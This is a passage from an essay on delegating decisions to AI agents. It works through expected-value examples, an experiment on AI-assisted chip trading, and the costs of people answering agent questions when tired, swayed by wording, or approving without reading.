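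An agent's better information can also fail to help the principal if their values differ. Suppose a box holds a loss of $5, a gain of $3 or a gain of $8, each equally likely. A principal who always opens it makes $2 on average. An agent that has the same values and can rule out one of the two wrong amounts would raise this to $2.33. But in the paper's example the agent also has a private stake in opening the box, equally likely to gain it $4 or cost it $3. The principal's average falls to $1.92 because the agent sometimes opens the box when it should leave it shut, or the reverse.

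A third example shows the effect of reach. The principal has access to three boxes and the agent to five, including two that contain only gains. If each party is equally likely to face any box within its reach, the principal makes an average of 67 cents alone and $1.90 through the agent, so the principal would benefit from using the agent for any fee less than $1.23. Herrmann and colleagues point out that greater reach can also leave the principal worse off, by giving the agent access to worse options.

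The result supports limited permissions, such as letting an agent reorder printer paper but not run a bank account. Applying it to a particular agent is harder, because the principal needs to know how likely the agent's preferences are to differ from their own and what choices the agent will face. In the lottery experiment, people could not reliably tell which of two agents matched them better. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning from repeated trials when the stakes are low, but people can't do that when buying a house.

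### Tired, influenced and inattentive principals

Long lists of questions take up people's time and can make their answers worse. Strange Loop Canon describes an experiment by Manning, Rusak and Horton in which people wrote a few paragraphs about the job they wanted, then ranked between 10 and 100 options. As the list grew, people's effort levelled off and their choices became less stable. A written description takes the same effort however many jobs a language model then compares. Because of fatigue, an agent that asks questions directly has reason to ask the most valuable ones first, since later answers may be too unreliable to act on.

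Questions can also change what people want. Li and colleagues compared the final judgements of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph, and saw no shift. But they had only 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, so a shift of 20 percentage points on a single question could easily have been chance. The comparison would also miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. In Fell's energy study, one participant changed his stated objection after reading his agent's answer. An agent that asks "Would you like to save $120?" may get a different reply from one that asks "Would you mind spending the night in an airport?" Researchers could test this by randomly varying the wording. If the answers differed a lot, the value of the question would be hard to define, because the 30 per cent would depend on how the agent asked.

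Many agents ask for approval rather than about preferences, which leaves the principal free to reject a good proposal. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), Zhu, Thain and colleagues had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with help from an AI system. In one game it recommended trades, in another it commented on trades people had drafted, and in a third it could act for them. The recommendations were the most popular, chosen by 44 per cent of people, while 19 per cent chose the version that could act for them. Yet groups made significantly larger total gains only when the system could act. In the other versions, people often changed or ignored proposals that would have made the group better off.

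This is a favourable case for delegation because the experimenters set the value of each chip to each player. An agent buying a house isn't given comparable values, and a principal who overrules it may have information it lacks.

Approving everything unread is the opposite mistake, and it can make asking worse than not asking. Suppose the agent proposes the cheaper flight, and the traveller answers correctly if they read the message but otherwise taps "approve". Asking gains an average of $36 when they read the message and loses an average of $174 when they don't. If they leave more than about 17 per cent of messages unread, the agent would do better to buy the usual flight without asking.

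The agent could instead ask the traveller to type the longest layover they would accept, which is hard to do without reading the question. Researchers could also measure the problem by adding a few proposals that people have already said they would refuse and counting how many they approve.
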